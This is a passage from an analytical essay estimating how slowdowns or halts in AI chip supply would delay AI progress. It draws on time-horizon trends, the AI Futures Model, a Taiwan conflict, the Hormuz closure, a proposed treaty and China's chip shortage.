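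The slowdown moves the date at which AI can do one-month tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the simple trend. The forecast is mainly an illustration, since one company's plans can change quickly, but the pattern in the delays follows from the arithmetic. Milestones reached before 2028 aren't delayed, while any progress still needed after that happens at the slower pace. Longer tasks and higher reliability come later on the trend, so they are delayed more.

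The longer delays may matter more in practice. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that a given 50% horizon doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI. Where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, automation may be worthwhile only at a success rate of 98% or more. A forecaster interested in when companies can delegate work to AI should therefore expect a slowdown to cause a longer delay than the 50% figure implies.

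The flattening among the largest Llama and Qwen models would make the delays even longer. Letting γ decline as compute grows slightly improved the paper's fit, to an R² of 0.972, and lengthened the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven. With declining returns, each further milestone needs a larger increase in compute, which the developer has to obtain during the years of slow growth. If γ rises instead, the main results overstate the delay.

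### The faster trend since 2024

The paper's assumption of a steady trend looks weaker than it did in 2025. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, and in early 2026 the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, horizons grow 1.75 times as fast. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, a developer whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would have needed about elevenfold growth to produce that increase. OpenAI's data-centre power only about tripled each year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. With more efficient chips taken into account, its computing power still grew only about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

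Measurement error probably doesn't explain the change. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that METR fits a separate curve to each model, relating its chance of success to task length, so the fit for one model can't pull another towards a smooth trend. But every model faces the same tasks, so mistakes in the task lengths affect them all. METR averages its human testers' times in a way that gives less weight to very slow ones. A simple average would increase the measured task lengths by about 25%, which would raise every horizon by a similar factor and not change the doubling time. METR also leaves out most failed human attempts, and counting those as evidence of longer tasks would increase the measured lengths. People presumably fail more often at long tasks, so this correction would, if anything, make recent growth look faster.

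*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, attributes the acceleration to reinforcement learning, which can catch up with pre-training only once. If that is right, growth should return to its old rate, with a lasting lead of less than a year over the old trend. The Whitfill model would then still describe the long run, but all its dates would be slightly too late.

Kokotajlo, who gave the same explanation, noted in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that other benchmarks had also sped up, which is evidence against a cause specific to time horizons. But he also thought it plausible that the trend had begun to curve upwards permanently. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length effectively has an infinite time horizon, so the trend has to steepen before AI reaches that point. With his other settings unchanged, replacing this upward curve with a steady exponential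 pushed the forecast for the automated coder back five years, to 2034. Using the recent four-month doubling time brought it forward again to 2030. The choice of curve can therefore move a forecast date as much as a serious slowdown in compute can.

The Llama and Qwen test suggests that γ has not been rising, since its results curve slightly in the opposite direction. The test varies only compute, with methods fixed, whereas METR's trend reflects everything that developers changed. Better training methods are therefore a more likely cause of the acceleration than growing returns to compute. METR's work on Anthropic also supports this, since the company's progress sped up without faster growth in its compute. That speedup is a problem for the second equation, in which only experiment compute can speed up algorithmic progress.

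Faster growth in the time horizon also shortens the delay from any later slowdown. Suppose a milestone requires a time horizon 16 times today's, or four doublings, and compute growth halves 18 months from now. At seven months per doubling, the milestone would take 28 months without the slowdown and 38 with it. At four months per doubling, AI reaches it in 16 months, before compute growth slows.

### What the equations imply for a supply stop

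Whitfill and colleagues don't calculate what happens if compute stops growing altogether. Their shortcut formula would give zero horizon growth immediately, but it assumes that algorithmic progress has already settled at its new rate, which takes many years when compute is fixed. The calculations below extend their equations and are not results from the paper.

If E is constant, the second equation has an exact solution:

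A(t) = A₀ × (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β)

Here A₀ is the quality of algorithms when compute growth stops, g₀ is their growth rate at that moment, and t is the number of years since. The growth rate after t years is g₀/(1 + β × g₀ × t), which keeps falling but never reaches zero.

The paper's estimate of g₀ is 1.265, which means algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If we round g₀ to 1.25 and set β to 1, algorithms become 1 + 1.25 × 3, or 4.75, times as efficient in the three years after compute stops growing. At the old rate, they would have become about 43 times as efficient. The growth rate of efficiency halves within ten months and falls to about a tenth of its original value after seven years.

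The table also uses the paper's γ of 0.454 to convert algorithmic progress into time horizons. If training compute grows fourfold a year before the stop, these values reproduce the old seven-month doubling time. The figures are multiples of the level at the stop, after which training and experiment compute stay fixed.

| Years after the stop | Algorithms, β = 0.5 | Algorithms, β = 1 | Algorithms, β = 2 | Time horizon, β = 1 | Time horizon without a stop |
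|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 4.75 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 36 |
| 5 | 17 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 400 |
| 10 | 53 | 13.5 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 160,000 |

With β at 1, the first doubling of the time horizon takes almost three years, and the second takes another 13. The last column is included only for scale, because a trend extended for ten years is too uncertain to rely on. The starting rate, g₀, is also uncertain. The paper's 95% interval for it runs from 0.667 to 3.614, which would put the three-year gain in algorithms between 3-fold and about 12-fold.

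This is the most pessimistic version of a supply stop, because it assumes developers can only run the same experiments on the same chips. In practice, they could enlarge their training runs for a while. Epoch AI thinks that if growth in a developer's total compute slowed, the developer could still scale training fivefold a year for one or two more years by giving training a larger share. The earlier estimate was that the installed stock leaves room for one to three years of such growth. With γ at 0.454, that growth alone would multiply the time horizon by about 2 to 9. Adding three years of slower algorithmic progress would bring the horizon to 4 to 18 times its level at the stop. On the old trend, that much progress would have taken 14 to 29 months, so after three years developers would be roughly 7 to 22 months behind.

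Those figures are somewhat generous, because chips moved to larger training runs can't run experiments. Once developers have used up the headroom, nearly every further year adds a year of delay.

Continued hiring raises the time horizon, but slowly. In the version of the model with human researchers, if staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year after compute stops growing, the time horizon after three years is 2.4 times its starting level, compared with 2.0 times without the added staff. After ten years it is 7.3 times, compared with 3.3. In the long run it doubles about every five years. But a company whose compute has stopped growing might not keep adding staff at that pace for a decade.

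### Halting compute growth in the AI Futures Model

Around March 2026, one of the AI Futures Model's developers used the model to simulate a halt in compute growth and posted the results on LessWrong. The results were part of a discussion of a proposal by the American senator Bernie Sanders to halt data centre construction, which became the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The runs use Kokotajlo's settings and stop the growth of both training and experiment compute on a chosen date. In the model, superintelligence means an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

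| | No halt | Halt at the start of 2027 | Halt at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Wait from the date of the halt | – | About 12 years instead of 3 | 2.2 years instead of 1.2 |
| From automated coder to superintelligence | 1.33 years | Well over 5 years | 4 years |
| Superintelligence | 2031 | 2044 or later | About 2035 |

The dates in the last row come from adding up the other rows. The automated coder takes about four times as long to arrive with the 2027 halt and less than twice as long with the 2029 halt.

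The developer also rebuilt the fourfold figure by hand. In the model, ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, an estimate based on interviews and surveys. A hundred times as many human coders roughly doubles it, and the developer raised this to threefold to allow for other research staff. Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year, slowing to twofold by 2030. Human labour is growing about twofold a year, slowing to 1.5-fold. Growth in compute therefore raises research effort by 30–55% a year, and growth in labour raises it by 10–20%.

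On these numbers, compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. If compute stops growing, only the other 30% remains, so algorithmic progress gradually slows towards 30% of its normal rate. The slowdown is small at first because the developer lacks only the chips it would have added later. Over the first 12 years, algorithms improve at about half their normal rate on average. Training compute, which normally provides the other half of overall progress, contributes nothing more, so overall progress averages about a quarter of its original speed.

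This check is rough, and it shares its inputs with the model, so it isn't independent evidence. The result depends heavily on how much progress comes from each source. If algorithms supplied 60% and training compute 40%, the same arithmetic would leave 30% of the speed, a 3.3-fold slowdown. The AI Futures Project has said that software supplies most of the progress in the majority of its simulations. The hand calculation also ignores AI systems that help with research. They would soften the slowdown at first, but the shortage of experiments limits the benefit of more coding labour, and the model caps the gain from coding at a factor of 15. The developer thought these effects might roughly cancel.

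### Why the date matters

If compute growth halts at the start of 2029 instead of two years earlier, the delay to the automated coder shrinks from about nine years to one. After a halt, developers keep the compute they already have but can't add to it. By the later date, they would have two more years of new chips, better algorithms found with those chips, and AI systems that do more of the research.

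A halt in 2029 would come closer to the milestone than a halt in 2027. Algorithmic progress slows only gradually after a halt, so a short wait ends before the worst of the slowdown. If algorithms kept improving at full pace and training compute contributed nothing, progress would run at about half speed, and a wait of 1.2 years would become 2.4. The model gives 2.2 years, which suggests that the loss of growth in training compute causes most of the delay in the 2029 case. In the 2027 case, the wait is long enough for the slowdown in algorithms to add to the delay.

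For the same reason, the published runs are already out of date. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median for the automated coder had moved to mid-2028. A halt at the start of 2027 would come only about 18 months before that, so it would resemble the 2029 run more than the 2027 one. If it stretched the wait by the same factor of 1.8, the automated coder would arrive in autumn 2029, a delay of about 15 months. The project's November dates are much earlier. If they are right, a halt in 2027 would probably have less effect on the automated coder and more on what follows it.

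A stop in chip supply would also affect a leading developer later than the halts in these runs, which freeze its compute on a single day. If the developer kept its compute growing for a year or two by using chips that were still awaiting installation or renting chips from other users, the effects would be those of a later halt. The two runs show how much difference a later halt can make.

### After the automated coder

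Halting compute growth lengthens the time from automated coder to superintelligence, even when the halt comes late. By then AI does all the coding, so experiments are the scarce input and more coding labour adds less and less. The model's developer thought the threefold slowdown in the 2029 run was probably a slight underestimate, because the model leaves out AI systems that speed up chip design. Without a halt, those systems would bring superintelligence sooner, so a halt would cause a greater slowdown.

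Better "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results, can still speed up research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes what happens if only taste improves, with no extra compute or coding. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, so if the first takes a year, ten take about 26 years. But in 38% of the simulations, each doubling is faster than the last. In 17%, each takes less than 70% as long as the one before, so any number of doublings would take less than three and a half times as long as the first.

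If compute growth stops, AI could still advance from an automated coder to superintelligence within a few years on existing chips, provided its research taste improves quickly enough. Otherwise, it could stay near the level of an automated coder for a long time. A single model run with one set of parameters shows only one of these outcomes. There is little evidence on how fast taste will improve, because the project estimated the rate from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other skills.

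Losing chips at this stage would slow progress more than a halt in compute growth would. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, another LessWrong post based on the AI Futures Model, compares two developers with frozen inputs, one of which first loses 90% of its R&D compute. That developer takes about six times as long as the other to make the same progress, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. This slowdown is in addition to any caused by the freeze itself.

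The post also changes how the model counts training. The original version multiplies today's algorithms by all the training compute a developer has ever used, as if a new method could improve training that finished years ago. In the revised version, a new method only improves training from then on. The slowdown after a tenfold cut then works out as

slowdown = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

where r is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort and β again measures how much harder ideas get. If r is 2.5 and β is 1, the slowdown is fivefold. If ideas don't get harder at all, the slowdown is only r. If they get harder extremely fast, it approaches the full factor of ten.

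The change makes much less difference to a supply stop, because developers can keep training with new algorithms at the same rate as before. If algorithms improve as in the earlier calculation and training compute had been growing fivefold a year, effective compute rises 28-fold in the three years after a stop under the original method and 26-fold under the revised one. Both figures are far above the 4.75-fold gain from algorithms alone, because the methods add up compute as if training were one continuous run for as long as the chips keep working. A developer that starts each model from scratch would gain less.

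### How the two models differ

| Assumption | Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to algorithmic progress | Experiment compute; an appendix adds human staff | Experiment compute, human labour and AI labour |
| Time horizon and effective compute | Each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor | Later doublings of the horizon take less effective compute, in the main settings |
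| AI that speeds up AI research | None | Grows with AI capability; shortages of experiments limit it |
| Algorithms long after compute stops growing | Growth rate falls towards zero if staff numbers are fixed | Growth rate falls towards about 30% of normal while human labour keeps growing |
| Source of the main values | Fits to past data and to 30 data points from open models | METR's trend, surveys of researchers and the forecasters' judgement |
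| Published result | Slower growth after 2028 delays one-month tasks by 4 years at 50% reliability and 7 at 80% | A halt delays the automated coder by about 9 years if it comes in 2027 and by 1 year if it comes in 2029 |

The published results describe different events, so they can't be compared directly, but the extension to a supply stop allows a closer comparison. In the AI Futures run with a 2027 halt, progress that would otherwise have taken three years takes 12. Under the Whitfill equations, with β at 1 and nothing else growing, time horizons grow only as much in the 12 years after a stop as they would have in about one year on the old trend.

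Most of the gap comes from what each calculation allows to grow. If staff numbers keep rising 1.6-fold a year, the Whitfill figure rises to 1.9 years of progress. Using the headroom for larger training runs adds another 0.6 to 1.8 years, for a total of 2.5 to 3.7, a range that includes the AI Futures result of three years. The match is partly luck, because the AI Futures run has no growth in training compute and includes some help from AI researchers. Still, the two models are closer on the effect of fixed compute than they appear from their headline numbers. They differ more on how far away the milestones are. That distance largely determines the length of the delay, which is why the runs for 2027 and 2029 differ so much.

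## Events that could stop new supply, and what China's shortage shows

The modelled halts in compute growth begin on a chosen day, apply to every developer and never end, but real events would rarely do all three. A war could destroy chip factories within days while data centres elsewhere kept running. An export rule could cut off one country's developers and leave more chips for everyone else. The table compares five events. Two of them, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and the American rule on rented chips, happened in 2026.

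| Event | Fall in new supply | Who loses chips | Duration | Installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War that destroys Taiwan's fabs | Almost immediate, and most of the world's leading-edge output | Everyone, including China | Estimates run from 20 months to 15 years | Keep running unless the fighting reaches data centres |
| Blockade of Taiwan | Within weeks; the depth depends on power and shipping | Everyone | The blockade itself plus the time to restart | Keep running |
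| Closure of the Strait of Hormuz | Little or none expected | Mainly planned data centres in Europe, Asia and the Gulf | Months | Keep running, apart from sites that Iran hits |
| Agreed halt to chip production | Complete, from an agreed date | Everyone | As long as the agreement holds | Keep running under inspection |
| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Partial; existing providers have 90 days to get a licence | Developers in China and other restricted countries | Until Washington changes it | Chips in China keep running; rented ones may go to other customers |

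### War or blockade around Taiwan

Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. Plants in America offer limited protection because manufacturers still send American-made chips to Taiwan for packaging. In a war, TSMC's Arizona fab could keep producing wafers but have almost nowhere to get them packaged.

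If only the fabs closed, chips could keep shipping for nearly four months, but if the packaging plants closed on the same day, shipments would end in about two months.

A blockade would leave the factories standing but could cut off their electricity. Taiwan gets 30–40% of its power from gas, which arrives by ship. The newsletter Aroko describes wargames by the think tank CSIS in which a blockaded Taiwan ran out of gas in under two weeks. In another wargame, by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, sustained pressure on gas imports halved the grid's capacity and forced a choice between powering hospitals and powering chip fabs. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, so half the grid could still run its fabs if the government put them first. But a complete blockade would stop supply even if the fabs had power, because they need imported materials and spare parts, and the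 finished chips have to be shipped out.

Memory is the best-placed part of the supply chain outside Taiwan. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, control nearly 80% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). They could keep making it, but it is no use for AI until someone packages it with logic dies. Sosis points out in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* that, for logic, the United States would have the Arizona fab and whatever Intel could make. Samsung also makes advanced logic.

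Sosis thinks Chinese fabs would probably survive a war that wasn't centrally about AI. They make very little, though. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith cited an IFP estimate that Huawei would produce 1–2% as much AI computing capacity that year as the United States. The American figure presumably includes chips that Nvidia and others design in the United States and have made in Taiwan, so it doesn't measure what the United States could make alone.

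If the surviving plants could supply a tenth of what chip companies were selling at the end of 2026, they would add about 4.5 million H100e a year on the recent trend. That is 8% of the roughly 53 million sold by then, about enough to replace the chips that wear out. Losing 90% of new supply would therefore affect the world's stock of chips almost as much as losing all of it.

#### How long recovery would take

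Sosis cites two estimates of how long the loss would last. One is that other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other is that the world's microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

Catching up with TSMC's chip quality is different from restoring chip output. Another company could catch up by making equally good chips at one plant, without coming close to TSMC's volume. A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years to build, so output could recover within 20 months only if owners converted existing fabs.

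The 15-year estimate assumes the loss of Taiwan's whole chip industry. Other countries would have to spend trillions of dollars on plants, replace the specialised suppliers around them, and relearn what TSMC's engineers know about getting working chips out of a new process. This scenario is close to a worst case, and the estimate covers every kind of microprocessor. AI chips take only a small share of advanced logic wafers, and their designers can outbid almost anyone. Once some advanced lines were running outside Taiwan, production of AI chips would probably recover years before production of chips for phones and cars.

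A gap of several years fits the construction times better than either figure. New American plants would shorten it only gradually. In 2024 the US Semiconductor Industry Association expected domestic chip manufacturing to triple by 2032, so much of the increase could come too late for a war this decade. A 20-month gap would end at about the time developers ran out of room for larger training runs on their existing chips, while a 15-year gap would outlast most of those chips.

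War could also destroy existing chips. If either government came to see AI as decisive during the fighting, Sosis would expect attacks on data centres as well as fabs. Buyers might have less money for the remaining chips, since a war would frighten the investors who pay for them.

#### How likely an invasion is

American intelligence agencies judge that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification, according to the annual threat assessment by ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates the agencies. They add that Chinese officials know a seaborne invasion would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

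According to Army Times (2026), the Pentagon had said a few months earlier that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. This is consistent with the agencies' assessment, because an army can prepare for a war that its leaders haven't decided to start. Some China experts consider that assessment faulty, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In spring 2026, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 20% chance that China would invade by the end of 2027.

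The agencies' judgment is also narrow. It concerns present plans and a single year, and their section on Taiwan does not mention a blockade.

#### A simulated invasion

The LessWrong post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* simulates an invasion in March or November 2026. It uses two fictional companies from AI 2027, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. The invasion cuts OpenBrain's supply of new chips by a factor of 18. The American government responds by giving OpenBrain the chips of its domestic rivals, which multiplies OpenBrain's compute by 2.5. That increase equals about nine months of growth at the old rate, but afterwards OpenBrain's compute rises only 13% in a year, when it would have more than tripled without the invasion.

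The post considers two assumptions about how progress depends on compute. If progress is proportional to compute and the invasion comes in November, OpenBrain and DeepCent will each have performed 3 × 10²⁹ operations by 41 months after May 2025. America will have lost its lead by then, and the post concludes that it could no longer slow down for safety without falling behind.

Much of this result comes from an omission in the code. According to the post, an invasion would force both countries to rely on domestic chips, but the code cuts only OpenBrain's supply. DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year during the war, so it overtakes OpenBrain's about 13 months after the invasion. With the same 18-fold cut, DeepCent would take about four years to overtake OpenBrain.

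Other assumptions are weak too. OpenBrain's supply starts growing 3.4-fold a year again in the month after the invasion, which assumes the remaining fabs can expand faster than fabs ever have in peacetime. The merger of the American companies is a guess, and both invasion dates have passed without a war. Simple arithmetic still shows that a developer that loses most of its new supply has nearly flat compute for the first year or two, and that taking over rivals' chips provides only a one-time increase.

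### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026 affected a different part of the supply chain. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped, which cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and around a third of its helium. Fabs in Taiwan and South Korea rely on gas for much of their electricity and on helium to cool their wafers. South Korea's main share index fell almost 20% when the war broke out. *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (Axios, 2026) described the war as a threat to chipmakers' supply of materials.

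Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) explains why the fabs would probably keep running even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, under 3% of its revenue, and its operating margin was above 50%. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%, but TSMC would still have made a profit if power prices had risen tenfold, which would have brought its electricity bill to nearly 30% of revenue.

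Helium was the greater worry because the Gulf supplies a larger share of the world's total. But chipmakers use only about a quarter of the world's helium, and they can pay more for it than most other users. Fortune (2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had enough to last until at least June, although liquid helium keeps for only about 45 days in its containers. Moody's warned that Qatar would not resume production immediately even if the fighting eased. The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought the scare seemed overstated in the near term for advanced chips. It was less confident about small fabs in Malaysia and Vietnam, which have thinner margins and smaller reserves.

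Later figures fit Epoch AI's forecast. The world's computing capacity and shipments of Google's chips both kept growing rapidly later in 2026. The war may have reduced the supply of new chips somewhat, but it clearly did not stop it.

Expensive electricity was even less of a threat to installed chips. Power for one H100 costs roughly $1,000 a year at American prices, while renting out the chip brings in over $15,000, so owners would keep it running even if electricity cost several times as much. Planned data centres were more vulnerable, because a 10–20% rise in total costs could be enough to get a project cancelled. The main threat to running machines was physical attack. Iranian strikes disrupted Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy the gigawatt site under construction for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates.

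Epoch AI thought the most important direct effect might be on funding. Gulf investors had reportedly planned up to $300 billion of AI investments in total, and a long closure would cut the oil income that would pay for them. But these investors contributed tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with about $1 trillion of capital spending on AI.

Aroko calls the Iran war a preview of what China could do to Taiwan. The comparison holds for gas, since Taiwan had to look for other suppliers at once. However, high margins protected chipmakers in 2026 because gas and helium were still for sale elsewhere, whereas a blockade would keep tankers out of port no matter how much chipmakers offered to pay.

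### An agreed halt

Governments could also stop production on purpose. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. It drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The parties would find existing AI chips, move them to monitored sites and track new ones as factories make them. People could keep using today's models. Chip production would continue, and the parties would ban all new AI chips only as a fallback.

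The treaty would mainly limit how people use the chips. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the approval threshold and five years to reach the prohibition threshold, so small hidden clusters would be of little use for training.

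*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for halting production itself. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and only ASML makes the machines they need, so inspectors would have few places to watch. A country building its own supply chain in secret would probably need more than a decade. Factories could still make phone chips under a halt. Delaying the halt would make inspection harder, because a later treaty would have to account for all the chips sold in the meantime. On the recent trend, chip companies would be selling nearly four million H100e a month by the end of 2026.

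If chip production halted, developers could still use the chips they already have and find more efficient algorithms for them. MIRI's researchers accept this, which is why the treaty also restricts research. If those restrictions failed, algorithms might become 4.75 times as efficient in three years, the middle case in the earlier calculation for fixed compute. A legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match a run of almost 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP using today's methods. That is slightly more than Scher and colleagues' figure for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025.

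The treaty's restrictions on research are the hardest to verify, because an idea for a better algorithm can spread by conversation. Fabs are easier to monitor because they are huge and have only a handful of suppliers. To catch illegal research, the treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers. The supplement estimates that hundreds or low thousands of people have the right skills, but says the number could be much higher.

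Production could also restart quickly, because a treaty, unlike a war, would leave fabs intact and making other chips. If memory and packaging plants stayed in working order, a government that pulled out could have new AI chips in roughly four months. A halt is therefore easier to try, since nobody gives up the ability to make chips, but it is a poor guarantee for a party that fears being cheated. The parties could lengthen the delay by dismantling the production lines that mainly serve AI, but that would cost much more.

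All of this requires rivals to agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They also acknowledge that there is no political will for their treaty.

### China's shortage

No frontier developer has completely lost its supply of new chips, but Chinese developers have come closest. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in 2023 it stopped Chinese companies from ordering them through foreign affiliates. Many of these companies then rented computing power in other countries, especially in South-east Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The Hindustan Times reports an IFP estimate that this remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips provide another fifth.

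Both shares are uncertain. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but the true figure could have been between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Epoch AI relies on indictments and press investigations, including a case in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. King (2026) argues in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's compute by over 60%, in which case rented chips would make up nearly 40% of the total.

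ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at about 2.8 million H100e, counting owned, smuggled and rented chips. That is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic together used at the end of 2025.

#### The rules of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilization, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, a little over half the estimated training compute for DeepSeek-R1.

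The rule treats linked data centres as one, and it applies when an intermediary trains a model for a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad, so an owner who starts using them for large Chinese customers needs permission. Companies that already provide such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

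The department will review applications case by case rather than refuse them all, according to the law-firm summary in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and it exempts systems that recommend products or posts. A Chinese developer could presumably still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected sites, which would be enough for experiments but not for a large training run.

Data centres inside the United States may be another gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that the department has few tools to control them, since a sale to a company operating in America is not an export, even if its parent company is foreign. Courts might also limit the rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department used to advise that providing computing power fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority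 over it.

#### What the companies expect

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and that updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. These are the most direct statements available on how scarcity affects a developer. However, they are forecasts, and executives have reason to prepare investors for disappointing results.

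Both companies have some protection. They and ByteDance are thought to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, and they get the best Chinese chips first. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have less protection. They lose money and must keep releasing new models to raise more. Traders in Hong Kong are also said to hold many of Nvidia's H200 chips. America has approved these for sale to China. Beijing has in effect blocked their import to help domestic chipmakers, but could let them in if the shortage became severe.

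Chinese chips can fill only part of the gap for now. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. The foundry SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is expanding slowly because it has trouble getting advanced tools. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) also identifies lithography and memory as the main bottlenecks. The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That would be a larger share of a market with fewer foreign chips, so China could still have too few.

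Developers are already adapting. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship on Huawei's. Until recently, most Chinese developers used domestic chips only to run models and preferred Nvidia's for training.

#### What the case can test

Chinese models were only about six months behind American ones before the new rule, despite years of restrictions. This small gap doesn't necessarily mean that compute matters less than forecasters assume, because scarcity may well have pushed Chinese developers towards better methods. In April 2026 testimony, Kyle Chan linked their focus on efficient models partly to the lack of large-scale compute and capital.

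But they had help that nobody would have if the supply of new chips stopped worldwide. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that even China's leaner models had benefited from restricted Nvidia chips and from capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. A developer that is behind can also copy what worked in other people's research. In a worldwide stop, the leading developers would have nobody ahead of them to copy.

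China also kept getting new chips through imports, smuggling and domestic production, so its developers' stock grew more slowly rather than not at all. For companies that rent chips, the November rule is worse than a supply stop in one respect, because it can take away chips they already use.

The effect may be hard to see. If a developer lost a quarter of its compute, the rough relationship estimated earlier for human researchers implies that its progress would slow by a factor of about 1.13. After a year, it would be about six weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, which is less than the usual gap between model releases. Developers that depend heavily on rented chips could lose much more of their compute, and all developers would also miss the growth they had planned.

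American developers tightened their defences against distillation in the same months as the chip shortage, so either could be the cause if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027. Comparing Chinese developers with each other could help to separate the two effects. All of them face the crackdown on distillation, but the conglomerates have stockpiles of chips and most of the smaller labs don't. If the smaller labs fall behind Alibaba and Tencent, the shortage is the likelier reason, although the conglomerates' greater wealth would explain some of the gap.

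China's shortage can also show what developers give up first. Tencent expects to slow its training, while the education-technology founder Jia Zijian says companies that build applications on existing models have noticed little change. Small labs can't easily slow training, because their funding depends on new models. They may have to cut experiments or service to customers instead, which would show more directly how much research suffers when training runs take a larger share of a limited supply.
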